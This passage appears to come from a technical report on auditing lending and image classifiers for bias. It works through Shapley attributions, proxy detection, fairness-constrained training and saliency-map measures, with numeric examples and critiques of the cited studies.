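The lender in the postcode example approves everyone in postcode X and nobody in Y. Suppose a model learned this rule after its developer deleted the group column, and an auditor who still has the group labels wants to explain why it approved an applicant from group A in postcode X.

With two features, the Shapley value averages over two orders, one that reveals the group first and one that reveals the postcode first. The auditor needs the expected output $v$ for each set of known features:

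| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Postcode X | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When no features are known, $v$ is 0.5 because the lender approves 100 of the 200 applicants. When the postcode is known to be X, approval is certain. The two definitions differ only when the auditor knows just the group. The interventional definition ignores the group and draws the postcode from all 200 applicants, half of whom live in X. The conditional definition draws it from the 100 applicants in group A, 80 of whom live in X.

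Each Shapley value is the average of two changes, one for revealing the feature first and one for revealing it second. The interventional values are

$$a_{\text{group}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\right] = 0$$

$$a_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.5)\right] = 0.5$$

and the conditional values are

$$a_{\text{group}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.8 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\right] = 0.15$$

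$$a_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.8)\right] = 0.35$$

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 0.5.

The conditional version can expose the proxy because knowing that someone belongs to group A makes postcode X, and therefore approval, more likely. Group membership gets a score of +0.15 for every applicant in A and −0.15 for every applicant in B, whether or not the lender approves them. The 0.30 difference is half the approval gap of 60 percentage points because group membership comes first in half of the orders.

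But the lender never uses the group, so the +0.15 is not a bonus for belonging to A. The score depends on both the model and the population. If the same lender moved to a city where both groups were spread evenly over the two postcodes, the conditional score would drop to zero without any change in the model.

The size of the conditional score also depends on the other columns. Suppose the lender adds a second column that repeats the postcode. The group now gets credit only in orders where it comes first, which are one third of the orders instead of half. The score falls from 0.15 to 0.10, although every decision stays the same. A regulator with a threshold of 0.12 would fail the lender before the change and pass it afterwards.

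An auditor who calculates both versions can tell whether a model uses the group column or only proxies for it. After the column is deleted, only the conditional score can be informative. That score is harder to estimate with real data because few applicants in a 28-column table, like the mortgage data, share the same values on more than a handful of columns. The auditor then has to model how the columns are related, which adds another source of error.

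### How to look for proxies

A column can contribute to a group disparity only if it is related to the group and the model uses it. To measure the relation, Papanikou and colleagues calculated Cramér's V between pairs of columns:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r - 1,\, c - 1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of categories in the two columns, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from those expected if the columns were independent. In the postcode example, the expected count is 50 applicants in each of the four combinations, but the actual counts are 80, 20, 20 and 80. Each differs from 50 by 30, so $\chi^2 = 4 \times 30^2 / 50 = 72$ and $V = \sqrt{72/200} = 0.6$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

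Papanikou and colleagues merged categories before calculating these values, for instance by reducing marital status to "married" and "other". Merging makes the table easier to handle but could hide a proxy. If an auditor merged "husband" and "wife" into one category, much of the link between relationship and sex would disappear.

The auditor can check whether the model uses a suspicious column by comparing the column's average signed attribution between the groups. The postcode's interventional score is +0.5 for everyone in X and −0.5 for everyone in Y. The average is therefore $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ in group A and −0.3 in group B. The difference of 0.6 accounts for the whole approval gap.

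This works because each person's Shapley values add up to that person's output minus the overall average. The differences between the groups' average Shapley values, summed over all the columns, therefore equal the difference in average output. Begley and colleagues use the same additive property. Conditional values would assign 30 of the 60 points to the group and 30 to the postcode, so interventional values are better for finding the column through which the disparity arises. The auditor must include everyone in the sample, not only people with favourable predictions, or the differences won't add up to the approval gap.

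Checking columns one at a time can miss proxies formed by several columns together. Suppose group A consists of young people in postcode X and old people in postcode Y, and group B of everyone else. If the four combinations of age and postcode are equally common, neither column alone predicts the group, but together they determine it. An auditor can look for such proxies by training a second model to predict the group from all the remaining columns, as Haque and colleagues did with text. If the second model does much better than always guessing the larger group, the columns contain a proxy. The auditor still has to check whether the lender's model uses it.

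The most direct test of a suspected proxy is to retrain the model without it, then measure the gap and the accuracy again. For Adult, this would mean deleting the relationship and marital status columns along with sex.

All of these checks require each person's group membership in the audit sample, linked to the model's inputs, and most also need the model's outputs. The model doesn't need the group column, so a lender should delete it from the model's inputs but keep it in records that an auditor can use. Public US mortgage records are helpful because they include applicants' sex, race and ethnicity alongside loan details.

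Guessing the missing labels from a proxy can badly distort the result. An auditor who assumed that everyone in postcode X belonged to A and everyone in Y to B would measure an approval gap of 100 points instead of 60. Small samples are also a problem, as they were with the hate speech classifiers. Even with 1,000 people per group and an approval rate of about half, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, so an audit could not reliably detect the 1.3-point change that followed the deletion of sex from Adult.

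To check equal opportunity, the auditor also needs to know who would have repaid. A lender normally observes repayment only for the people it approved, so the auditor can't tell from group labels alone whether the lender wrongly refused more people from one group than from the other.

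## Lending models trained to equalise outcomes

A lender can train a model until its decisions meet a fairness target, such as equal approval rates, instead of deleting the sensitive feature. This makes an attribution audit harder to interpret because many of the training methods use the sensitive feature, or features linked to it, to cancel a gap between groups that other features create. The attribution on the sensitive feature can then rise as the gap shrinks, and two applicants who receive the same decision can have very different attributions.

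### Induced discrimination

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, start from US discrimination law. They define direct discrimination as an unlawful influence of the sensitive feature on a decision when all other features stay fixed. Indirect discrimination comes from another feature whose link with the group is not legally acceptable, though some links are. For example, the University of California, Berkeley once admitted women to graduate school less often than men, but women had applied to departments with lower admission rates, so a model could fairly use department choice.

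Their third concept, induced discrimination, concerns the change from one decision process to another. It occurs when a new model gives a feature linked to the group a different influence from the one it had before. Suppose loan officers set interest rates by the rule

$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$$

where $x_1$ is salary and $z$ is race, with higher values for White applicants. The officers ignore the neighbourhood, $x_2$, which has a correlation of $r$ with race. If a developer deletes race and fits a linear model to the officers' decisions, the result is

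$$\hat y = \beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$$

assuming standardised variables and a salary unrelated to the other two. With $r = 0.5$, a neighbourhood one unit wealthier now lowers the rate by half a unit, although no officer ever considered it.

To measure direct influence, Grabowicz and colleagues use the marginal direct effect:

$$\mathrm{MDE}(z', z) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[f(X, z') - f(X, z)\right]$$

The auditor computes the marginal direct effect by drawing the other features from the whole population, switching the group label and averaging the change in output. The effect is zero for the lender that approves everyone in postcode X and nobody in Y. The lender that used the group label to bring both approval rates to 50% approves 62.5% of group A and all of group B in postcode X, and none of A and 37.5% of B in Y. Switching the label from A to B raises the chance of approval by 37.5 percentage points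 in either postcode, so the marginal direct effect is 0.375 even though the model has no approval gap.

Grabowicz and colleagues propose training a model with the sensitive feature and then averaging its output over the groups. In the interest rate example, this removes the influence of race without giving any to the neighbourhood. But for the lender with equal approval rates, it would bring back a gap of 37.5 points, because the label kept those rates equal.

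They compared this approach with several fair-learning methods on artificial data with two ordinary features and a group, raising the correlation between the first feature and the group from 0 towards 1. In one scenario, the outcome depended equally on both features and the group. In the other, it depended only on the second feature, so there was no direct discrimination to correct, although that feature had a correlation of 0.5 with the group.

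The reductions method searches for the most accurate model under a limit on group disparity. With a demographic parity target, it reduced the first feature's influence in the first scenario and lost accuracy. In the second, it relied more on the first feature as the correlation with the group grew, although that feature had no effect on the outcome. Reweighing, which changes the weights of the training data, and calibrated equalised odds, which adjusts a finished model's outputs by group, both used the group itself. This helped them offset the discrimination in the first scenario. In the second, they introduced discrimination in the opposite direction and were less accurate than the averaging approach.

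A linear version of the second scenario shows why an irrelevant feature becomes useful. Suppose the true outcome is $x_2$, the two features are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the group. A model that may not read the group, but whose score must be uncorrelated with it, does best with

$$\hat y = 0.5 x_2 - 0.5 x_1$$

The first feature predicts nothing, but subtracting it cancels the link between the model's output and the group. If the first feature were unrelated to the group, the model would have to ignore $x_2$ as well. An audit would find zero reliance on the group and a large attribution on a feature that should not affect the decision. Grabowicz and colleagues cite a warning that such constraints could harm women with short hair, because short hair is associated with men.

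The researchers found similar shifts on COMPAS, the German credit data and the Adult census data, where they tracked the two features most correlated with the group. In the German data, where the group was sex, these were age and number of dependants. Most of the fair-learning methods had smaller gaps in favourable predictions than the averaging approach, but they were significantly less accurate, and they either used the group or changed the influence of at least one tracked feature. To make the racial bias in COMPAS clearer, the researchers had removed 500 African-American defendants who did not reoffend, so the COMPAS result exaggerates the problem.

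Treating every such shift as discrimination assumes that the original influences were acceptable. If past discrimination lowered some applicants' salaries, a model that keeps salary's original influence also keeps the harm. Grabowicz and colleagues would have the lender correct the salaries first, which requires knowing how much discrimination lowered them.

### What demographic parity does to each coefficient

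For linear models, one can calculate exactly how a fairness target moves influence between features. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, derive the most accurate linear model whose predictions have the same distribution in every group. Their simplest case, which they adapt from earlier work by Chzhen and Schreuder, has features that are independent of the group and a separate constant $c_s$ for each group $s$:

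$$f(x, s) = \beta x + c_s \quad\longrightarrow\quad f_{\mathrm{DP}}(x, s) = \beta x + \sum_{s'} p_{s'} c_{s'}$$

Here $p_{s'}$ is the share of people in group $s'$. If two equally sized groups have constants of 5 and 1, both get 3 in the fair model. The slope $\beta$ does not change. The attribution on the group falls to zero along with the disparity, so an attribution audit works perfectly here.

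It stops working when the features themselves differ between groups. Suppose there is one normally distributed feature, with mean $\mu_s$ in group $s$, and let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the original predictions in that group. With $\bar m$ and $\bar\sigma$ as the population-weighted averages of the groups' mean predictions and standard deviations, the fair model is

$$f_{\mathrm{DP}}(x, s) = \bar m + \bar\sigma\,\frac{\beta(x - \mu_s)}{\sigma_s}$$

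The formula measures how far each person stands from the average of their own group, then converts this to a common scale. Rearranging gives a separate slope and constant for each group:

$$\beta_s = \frac{\bar\sigma}{\sigma_s}\,\beta, \qquad c_s = \bar m - \frac{\bar\sigma}{\sigma_s}\,\beta\mu_s$$

For example, a lender might use a credit score $x$ directly, without looking at the applicant's group. Group A has a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, group B has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12, and the groups are equal in size. The fair model is $1.25x - 20$ for A and about $0.83x + 13.3$ for B, so an applicant with a credit score of 60 gets 55 in group A and 63.3 in group B. The original model did not rely on the group at all but had a 10-point gap between the group means, which the fair model removes by using a different formula for each group.

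Tierny and colleagues describe the correction as setting the coefficient of the sensitive feature to zero. It does so, but the model still uses separate slopes and constants for each group. An auditor who read only that coefficient would wrongly conclude that the model ignored the group. Swapping the group label would reveal the difference of 8.3 points.

They also split a linear model's unfairness into four parts. With $\gamma$ as the coefficient on the group label $S$, and again one other feature,

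$$U = \gamma^2\mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(\beta\mu_S) + 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(S, \beta\mu_S) + \mathrm{Var}(\sigma_S)$$

The first part comes directly from the label and the second from differences in the feature's average. The third is the interaction between them, and the fourth comes from differences in how widely the predictions spread. For example, with the same group means, a slope of 1, equal spreads, and a label of 0 for A and 1 for B, the fourth part is zero.

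| Coefficient on the label | Direct | Indirect | Interaction | Total | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| −10 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| +10 | 25 | 25 | −50 | 0 | 0 |

An audit based on the size of the attribution would pass the first model and fail the other two equally, even though one of them doubles the gap and the other closes it. To tell those two apart, an auditor needs to know both the sign of the attribution and which group the other features favour.

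Tierny and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, none of them about lending. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between groups in the share of predictions below any given value.

| Prediction | Ordinary model | Sensitive feature deleted | Fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Law students' grades | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
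| Blood pressure in intensive care | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The typical prediction error rose from 0.15 to 0.19 for crime and hardly changed for the other two. Some unfairness remained, as expected when the method must estimate the groups' distributions from samples and real features aren't exactly normal. A lender can also remove only part of the gap by averaging the ordinary and fair models. In the credit score example, an equal mix would halve the 10-point gap and reduce $U$ to a quarter of its value, because $U$ is measured in squared units.

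### Equal decisions with different reasoning

A model with separate formulas for men and women can give a man and a woman the same decision for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, call this hidden procedural bias. Measures of group disparity cannot detect it. The paper's example is a lender that approves two financially similar applicants, one because of credit score and income, the other because of employment history and collateral.

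To look for it, they pair each applicant with a real person from the other group who has the same true outcome, such as having repaid, and the most similar financial features. An expert chooses those features, which must reflect the ability to repay, be legal to use and not be strong proxies for the group. The researchers prefer this to switching only the group label, because changing an applicant's race but not their postcode may produce a combination that hardly exists.

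They then compute integrated gradients for both people from one shared baseline, the average person with the first applicant's group and outcome. Using each person's own group average as the baseline would mix differences between the groups into the comparison. For example, an applicant earning \$60,000 in a group that averages \$50,000 is \$10,000 above the baseline, while a counterpart earning \$62,000 in a group that averages \$55,000 is only \$7,000 above it. Income would then get a smaller attribution for the higher earner, even if the model weighed income identically for both.

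With $u$ and $v$ as the two attribution vectors, the score for the pair is

$$\mathrm{CEC} = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{u}{\|u\|_2} - \frac{v}{\|v\|_2} \right\|_2$$

The name stands for counterfactual explanation consistency, although a high score means inconsistency. The score is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Popoola and Sheppard also train models with one penalty on the squared score and another on violations of equalised odds.

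The study compared these models with ones trained normally and ones trained with five fair-learning methods. It grouped people by sex in the German and Adult data, and as White or non-White in US mortgage records from 2024. It also generated 10,000 artificial applicants. In the table, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger.

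| Data | Training | AUC | Gap | CEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Ordinary | 0.735 | 0.210 | 0.559 |
| | Reductions | 0.620 | 0.212 | 0.544 |
| | CEC and equalised odds penalties | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.208 |
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.907 | 0.124 | 0.478 |
| | Reductions | 0.742 | 0.048 | 0.600 |
| | CEC and equalised odds penalties | 0.876 | 0.062 | 0.083 |
| Mortgages | Ordinary | 0.998 | 0.006 | 0.360 |
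| | Reductions | 0.744 | 0.045 | 0.394 |
| | CEC and equalised odds penalties | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.159 |
| Artificial | Ordinary | 0.992 | 0.049 | 0.293 |
| | Reductions | 0.970 | 0.023 | 0.624 |
| | CEC and equalised odds penalties | 0.996 | 0.019 | 0.275 |

The Adult data best support the claim that equal outcomes can hide different reasoning, because the reductions method cut the gap from 0.124 to 0.048 while the CEC score rose. The German data are weaker evidence because reductions left the gap as large as before. In the mortgage data, even the ordinary model had almost equal error rates and a CEC score of 0.360. But an AUC of 0.998 is suspiciously high for mortgage decisions, and one of the inputs may have revealed the outcome. The paper is also inconsistent about the improvement on the mortgage data, giving a final score of 0.26 in the text and 0.159 in the table.

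The cost in AUC was 0.042 for German credit, 0.031 for Adult and 0.003 for mortgages. Popoola and Sheppard emphasise another measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of good applicants that the model approves. For German credit it fell only from 0.826 to 0.815. But 70% of the applicants in that data set are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have an F1 score of

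$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.8235$$

When the researchers trained on the German data with the CEC penalty alone, the gap between men and women fell to exactly zero, and they suggest that consistent reasoning naturally leads to equal outcomes. Judging by its F1 score of 0.8235, however, that model very probably approved everyone. Its equal outcomes would then be as uninformative as the low unfairness of the Llama classifier that gave nearly every comment the same answer.

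A high CEC score also probably does not always mean different reasoning. Suppose a model adds standardised income and savings, with a baseline of zero for both. An applicant with values of 0.3 and 0.1 and a counterpart with 0.1 and 0.3 get the same total from the same formula. Their attributions equal those values, so the CEC score is 0.45. If the values were all 2 higher, the score would be only 0.05, because dividing by the length of the attribution vectors magnifies small differences between people close to the baseline.

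Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a model can score above zero even if it treats the groups identically, which they attribute to imperfect matches. Their results on artificial data suggest that this excess can be large. In that data, the labels depended only on financial features, which were independent of the group, so ordinary training was unlikely to produce biased reasoning. The ordinary model still scored 0.293, and they classed 39% of the applicants as cases of hidden bias. They don't state how large a difference counts as different reasoning, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

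The low scores after training with the CEC penalty are also weak evidence, because the researchers trained the models on the same score they then measured. An independent check would use another attribution method or, better, test how the two people's predictions respond to the same change in income.

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) compared disparities in outcomes with disparities in attributions across 140 trained models. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in equalised odds accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the attribution measure. That measure used a separate baseline for each group, a practice the same researchers later rejected. The weak correlation could therefore partly reflect differences between the groups' average applicants.

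### Attributing the disparity itself

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by explaining the group disparity instead of individual predictions. Begley and colleagues do this by giving each prediction a weight that depends on the person's actual group $a$, coded 0 or 1:

$$g_a(x) = f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the group's share of the population. Averaged over everyone, $g$ is the mean prediction in group 0 minus the mean prediction in group 1. The next step is to calculate Shapley values for $g$, with $x'$ drawn from the data to fill in the features outside $S$:

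$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[g_a(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\right]$$

The weight always uses the person's true group, even if the model cannot see it or the calculation has replaced the label in the input. Averaging the Shapley value of feature $i$ over everyone gives its contribution $\Phi_i$, and the contributions satisfy

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid a = 0] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid a = 1]$$

The result for each feature equals the difference between the groups' average ordinary Shapley values, the same calculation that attributed the approval gap to the postcode. For equalised odds, Begley and colleagues do this calculation separately for people with each true outcome. The results for the two lenders in the postcode example are as follows, in percentage points in favour of group A.

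| Lender | Group label | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the postcode | 0 | +60 | 60 |
| Uses the label to equalise approval rates | −37.5 | +37.5 | 0 |

The whole gap still appears under postcode for the lender with zero direct reliance. For the lender with equal rates, the table shows that postcodes give A an advantage and that the lender uses the label to cancel it.

Begley and colleagues retrained a model on the Adult data to ignore sex, and its predictions stayed the same for more than 98% of people. Sex then contributed nothing to the disparity, but the contributions of marital status and relationship rose. They also used adversarial training to make a model meet demographic parity. In that model, the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features. The best model of this kind was 84.7% accurate when the permitted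 gap was 10 percentage points and 83.0% accurate when it was 1 point.

Because the contributions must add up to the disparity, a developer cannot lower them all without reducing the disparity. This makes the method much harder to fool than an audit of one column. An auditor could also measure the disparity directly, without attributions, so the method is mainly useful for showing which features contribute to it. That breakdown is easier to manipulate than the total, since a developer could still move contributions between correlated features.

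The breakdown also treats the features as if none caused another. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of such methods, describes an alternative called FACTS, which divides the disparity among causal paths from the sensitive feature to the outcome. For example, a lender could then separate the effect of sex on income through occupation from its effect through working hours. The auditor would need to know the causal relations, which lenders seldom know.

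### Different attributions are not always unfair

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose that a model treats groups equally only if its Shapley values have the same distribution in each group. They test this by training a classifier to predict the group from the attributions. Since the attributions determine the prediction, this requirement is stricter than demographic parity. Both lenders in the last table would fail it. Their postcode attributions are positive for 80% of group A and 20% of group B because the groups live in different places.

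Attributions depend on the applicants as well as the model, so one formula applied to everyone can produce different attributions for different groups. This is the basic objection to treating such differences as unfairness. Whether a model should use postcodes or incomes is a separate question. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that US law allows a feature linked to a protected group if it meets a genuine business need.

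Even using different formulas for different groups can be justified. Years in the same job may be a weaker sign of reliability for people who have taken parental leave, so a model that weighted those years equally for everyone would judge some applicants less accurately. Tierny and colleagues' formula also gives each group its own slope whenever the spread of the original predictions differs between groups. A lender that wants equal outcomes with the smallest loss of accuracy may therefore have to use a different formula for each group.

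Popoola and Sheppard argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from judging men mainly on credit scores and women mainly on employment history, even if approval rates are equal. On that reading, a lender could not use the fair linear model, because it uses the applicant's group to choose the formula. The process also matters in practice, because people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they believe it was fair, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field.

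An auditor can at least find out which kind of difference is present. If the model takes the group as an input, the auditor can switch the label and keep everything else fixed. If no output changes, the model applies the same formula to both groups, and the differences in attributions come from the applicants' other features. A model without the label can still weigh income more heavily in postcode X than in Y, and so treat most members of A differently from most members of B. To detect this, the auditor could take two applicants with the same finances but different postcodes, raise both incomes by \$5,000 and compare how much each score changes.

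## Image classifiers after bias removal

An image classifier infers gender from patterns of many pixels, such as a hairline, a beard or a dress. No single pixel stands for gender the way a column in a table or a word in a comment can. An auditor therefore has to choose a part of the picture to stand for the sensitive feature, and the wrong choice can hide the bias. In the main experiment on debiased networks, the methods that retrained the network generally made error rates more equal and lowered the attributions in the chosen region. But attributions can also fall because the network has switched to another gendered cue, and an earlier study found that they are a poor guide to how much bias a network has.

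### From a saliency map to a number

A saliency map shows attributions as colours laid over the picture. Grad-CAM, a common method, produces a coarse map. The layers near an image network's output produce small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its gradient and adds them up. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores every pixel. It divides the output among the inputs to each layer in turn, working back to the picture and keeping the total constant.

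Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, draw a rectangle $R$ around the part of the picture $P$ that shows the protected attribute. If $p_k$ is the attribution of pixel $k$, the rectangle's share of the total is

$$\mathrm{RRF} = \frac{\sum_{k \in R} p_k}{\sum_{k \in P} p_k}$$

To compare a network before and after debiasing, they calculate the average drop per pixel in the rectangle and the fraction of its pixels where the attribution fell:

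$$\mathrm{ADR} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k \in R}\left(p_k^{\text{before}} - p_k^{\text{after}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{DIF} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k \in R} \mathbb{1}\left[p_k^{\text{after}} < p_k^{\text{before}}\right]$$

They also test whether the average drop across many images is statistically significant.

These numbers can be misleading. If the rectangle has 20 of 100 units of attribution before debiasing and 20 of 200 afterwards, its share halves although its own attribution is unchanged. Negative attributions can also make successful debiasing look like a failure. Suppose a necktie counts against the answer "smiling", so that its pixels average −0.4 before debiasing and 0 once the network ignores the tie. The average drop is then −0.4, and no pixel counts as having decreased. Taking absolute values first would prevent this, but Sztukiewicz and colleagues don't say whether they did. This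 could matter for their results, because they found strongly negative attributions on the neckties of people who were smiling.

### Smile detectors and neckties

Sztukiewicz and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to detect smiles. The protected attribute was wearing a necktie in the first set of experiments and wearing a hat in the second, and they did not test gender itself.

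They varied the correlation between neckties and smiles in the training data from 0 to 0.8 by removing pictures. If half the people wear ties and half smile, a correlation of 0.8 means that nine in ten tie wearers have the same smile label. The test pictures had no correlation between ties and smiles, so a network that had learned to rely on ties would make more mistakes on them. They again measured unfairness as the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, here between people with and without ties.

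The researchers compared five ways to debias the finished network. The simplest adjusts the threshold above which the network's score counts as a smile. Two adversarial methods train the network further with a fairness objective. The last two, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC, come from research on removing artefacts, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Both find a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the necktie. A-ClArC adds this direction to the activity during further training, so that the direction no longer helps to predict the label. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the direction, so it closely resembles the attribution penalty.

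Most of the methods reduced the gap in error rates. The adversarial method that trains a second network to infer the protected attribute reduced it most. It also lowered the attributions in the necktie region, although the averaged maps looked much the same. The ClArC methods changed the maps most visibly, and RR-ClArC removed nearly all the attribution from the necktie in three of the four combinations of necktie and smile. The ClArC methods also reduced the gap in error rates without training on any fairness measure, but they lost some accuracy. Results were similar with integrated gradients and with hats instead of neckties.

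Adjusting the threshold necessarily left the maps unchanged, because the maps explain the network's score and the threshold applies only afterwards. Suppose a network gives tie wearers a smile score 0.2 too low. Lowering the threshold for tie wearers from 0.5 to 0.3 corrects every decision, but the necktie stays as prominent in the map as before. An audit of the map would fail this system even though it no longer disadvantages tie wearers.

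Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that methods that improve fairness tend to improve attention to the protected region, and vice versa, the same claim they made in their July 2025 workshop version. It is encouraging that such different methods moved both measures the same way. But the researchers did not calculate how closely the size of the change in the maps followed the gain in fairness, and the threshold method changes decisions without changing the map. They also did not test whether the map can identify the individual photographs on which a debiased network is still biased.

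*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026), a later account by one of the researchers, reports that the networks consistently misread tie wearers as not smiling. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the link between ties and smiles, so the size of this effect is weak evidence about ordinary smile detectors. *DetoxAI* (Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that applies the debiasing methods to an existing network, and uses a smile detector biased against neckties as its example.

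### How the map can move to another gendered cue

The necktie is an unusually one-sided proxy for gender, because wearing one nearly proves that someone is a man, but not wearing one proves very little. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for removing concepts from image networks, reports that 11,890 CelebA pictures (7.3%) show a necktie, and 99.76% of these are labelled "male". Men make up 41.9% of the pictures according to *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024), so about 17% of the men wear a tie and almost none of the women do.

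Suppose a smile detector recognises men by their eyebrows and hair, and takes 20 points off every man's smile score. An auditor chooses the eyebrows and hair as the region representing gender, and the developer trains the network to ignore them. The network then learns to take 20 points off anyone in a tie. A man in a tie whose mouth contributes 60 points scores 40 both before and after the training.

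| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows' and hair's share of the attribution | 25% | 0% |
| Necktie's share of the attribution | 0% | 25% |
| Points lost by a man in a tie | 20 | 20 |
| Points lost by a man without a tie | 20 | 0 |
| Average points lost by men | 20 | 3.5 |

The shares use absolute values. The part of the map that reflects gender has moved off the face, so an auditor who checks only the chosen region finds no reliance on gender. The average gap between men and women has also shrunk by more than 80%, but men in ties are no better off than before. An auditor who looked at the whole map would see the necktie highlighted, but would still have to know that ties are linked to gender. The link to gender is obvious for a necktie but may not be for a background or a camera angle.

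*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) groups the dataset's labels statistically and places neckties with "male" and with labels for facial hair, ageing and body size. A network that penalises ties may therefore disadvantage older people as well as men.

Sztukiewicz and colleagues studied a shift in the opposite direction, from the necktie to the face. They regard this as an improvement because a smile is on the face, but so are most of the visible signs of gender. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the CelebA labels and found that the map for "male" was strongest around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. If a debiased smile detector's map is bright at the mouth, the detector may be responding to the smile, to lipstick or to a moustache.

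To measure how similar two maps are, Serianni and colleagues scale each one so that its values add up to one. For scaled maps $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$B(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sum_k \left(\frac{a_k + b_k}{2}\right)^2}$$

The similarity score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The map for "wearing lipstick" covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Its similarity to the map for "male" was 0.94, the highest of any label, while the lowest was 0.63. The network had probably learned to judge lipstick partly by whether the person looked like a woman. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their networks similarly relied in part on areas of the face that indicate gender when judging that necklaces and earrings were missing.

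High similarity between two maps can also wrongly suggest bias. The map for "eyeglasses" scored 0.86 against the map for "male", although the two predictions were only weakly correlated. Serianni and colleagues trained new networks to predict gender using only pictures of people with glasses. These networks relied mainly on the mouth, since the glasses hid the useful features around the eyes. So the original networks had probably used different features in the same place to predict glasses and gender. A map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not which colour, shape or texture it responds to there.

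The auditor can avoid this problem for the necktie by editing it out of each photograph and checking whether the smile score changes, just as an auditor can swap identity words in a comment. Gender is much harder to edit, because turning a man's face into a woman's changes many features at once, possibly including the smile. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that natural photographs don't come in matched pairs, with and without a concept, so they test whether a method has removed a concept only on pictures to which they can add it artificially.

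### Maps and the degree of bias

An earlier study, *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020), directly tested whether maps reflect how biased a network is. Tong and Kagal trained five versions of AlexNet, a small and now very old network, to tell doctors from nurses in pictures found through Google. They varied only the proportion of men among the doctors, with the reverse proportion among the nurses. They then inspected 50 Grad-CAM maps for each combination of gender and occupation, and counted a map as a sign of bias if it highlighted the face, the head, the hair or headwear typical of one gender.

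They also used TCAV, which works with concepts instead of regions. The auditor collects example pictures of a concept, such as "men", and finds the matching direction in the network's internal activity. The TCAV score is the percentage of pictures for which shifting the activity in that direction makes the class more likely. The last column below shows the difference between the scores for "men" and "women", averaged over doctors and nurses. The other figures, except the ratio, are also percentages or percentage points.

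| Men to women among doctors | Accuracy gap | Maps showing bias | Error gap among those maps | TCAV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 19 | 59.6 | 44.0 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 20 | 15.7 | 37.5 |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 16 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 18 | 17.6 | 32.5 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 19 | 39.3 | 34.5 |

The accuracy gap between men and women ranged from 2.0 to 25.9 points, but the share of maps showing bias stayed between 16% and 20%. With 200 maps per network, differences of that size could easily be chance. Even the balanced network's maps often highlighted faces, so an auditor who saw only one network could not have told whether its share was high. TCAV separated the balanced network from the others, but showed a larger gap for the 3:1 network than for the 0:1 network, whose accuracy gap was seven times as large.

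The error gap did better. It compares how often the network was wrong about men and about women, using only the maps that show bias. It ranked the five networks correctly except for swapping the two most biased. But each figure is based on only 6 to 13 such maps per combination of gender and occupation. The method also requires the gender of everyone in the pictures, which is enough to calculate the accuracy gap directly.

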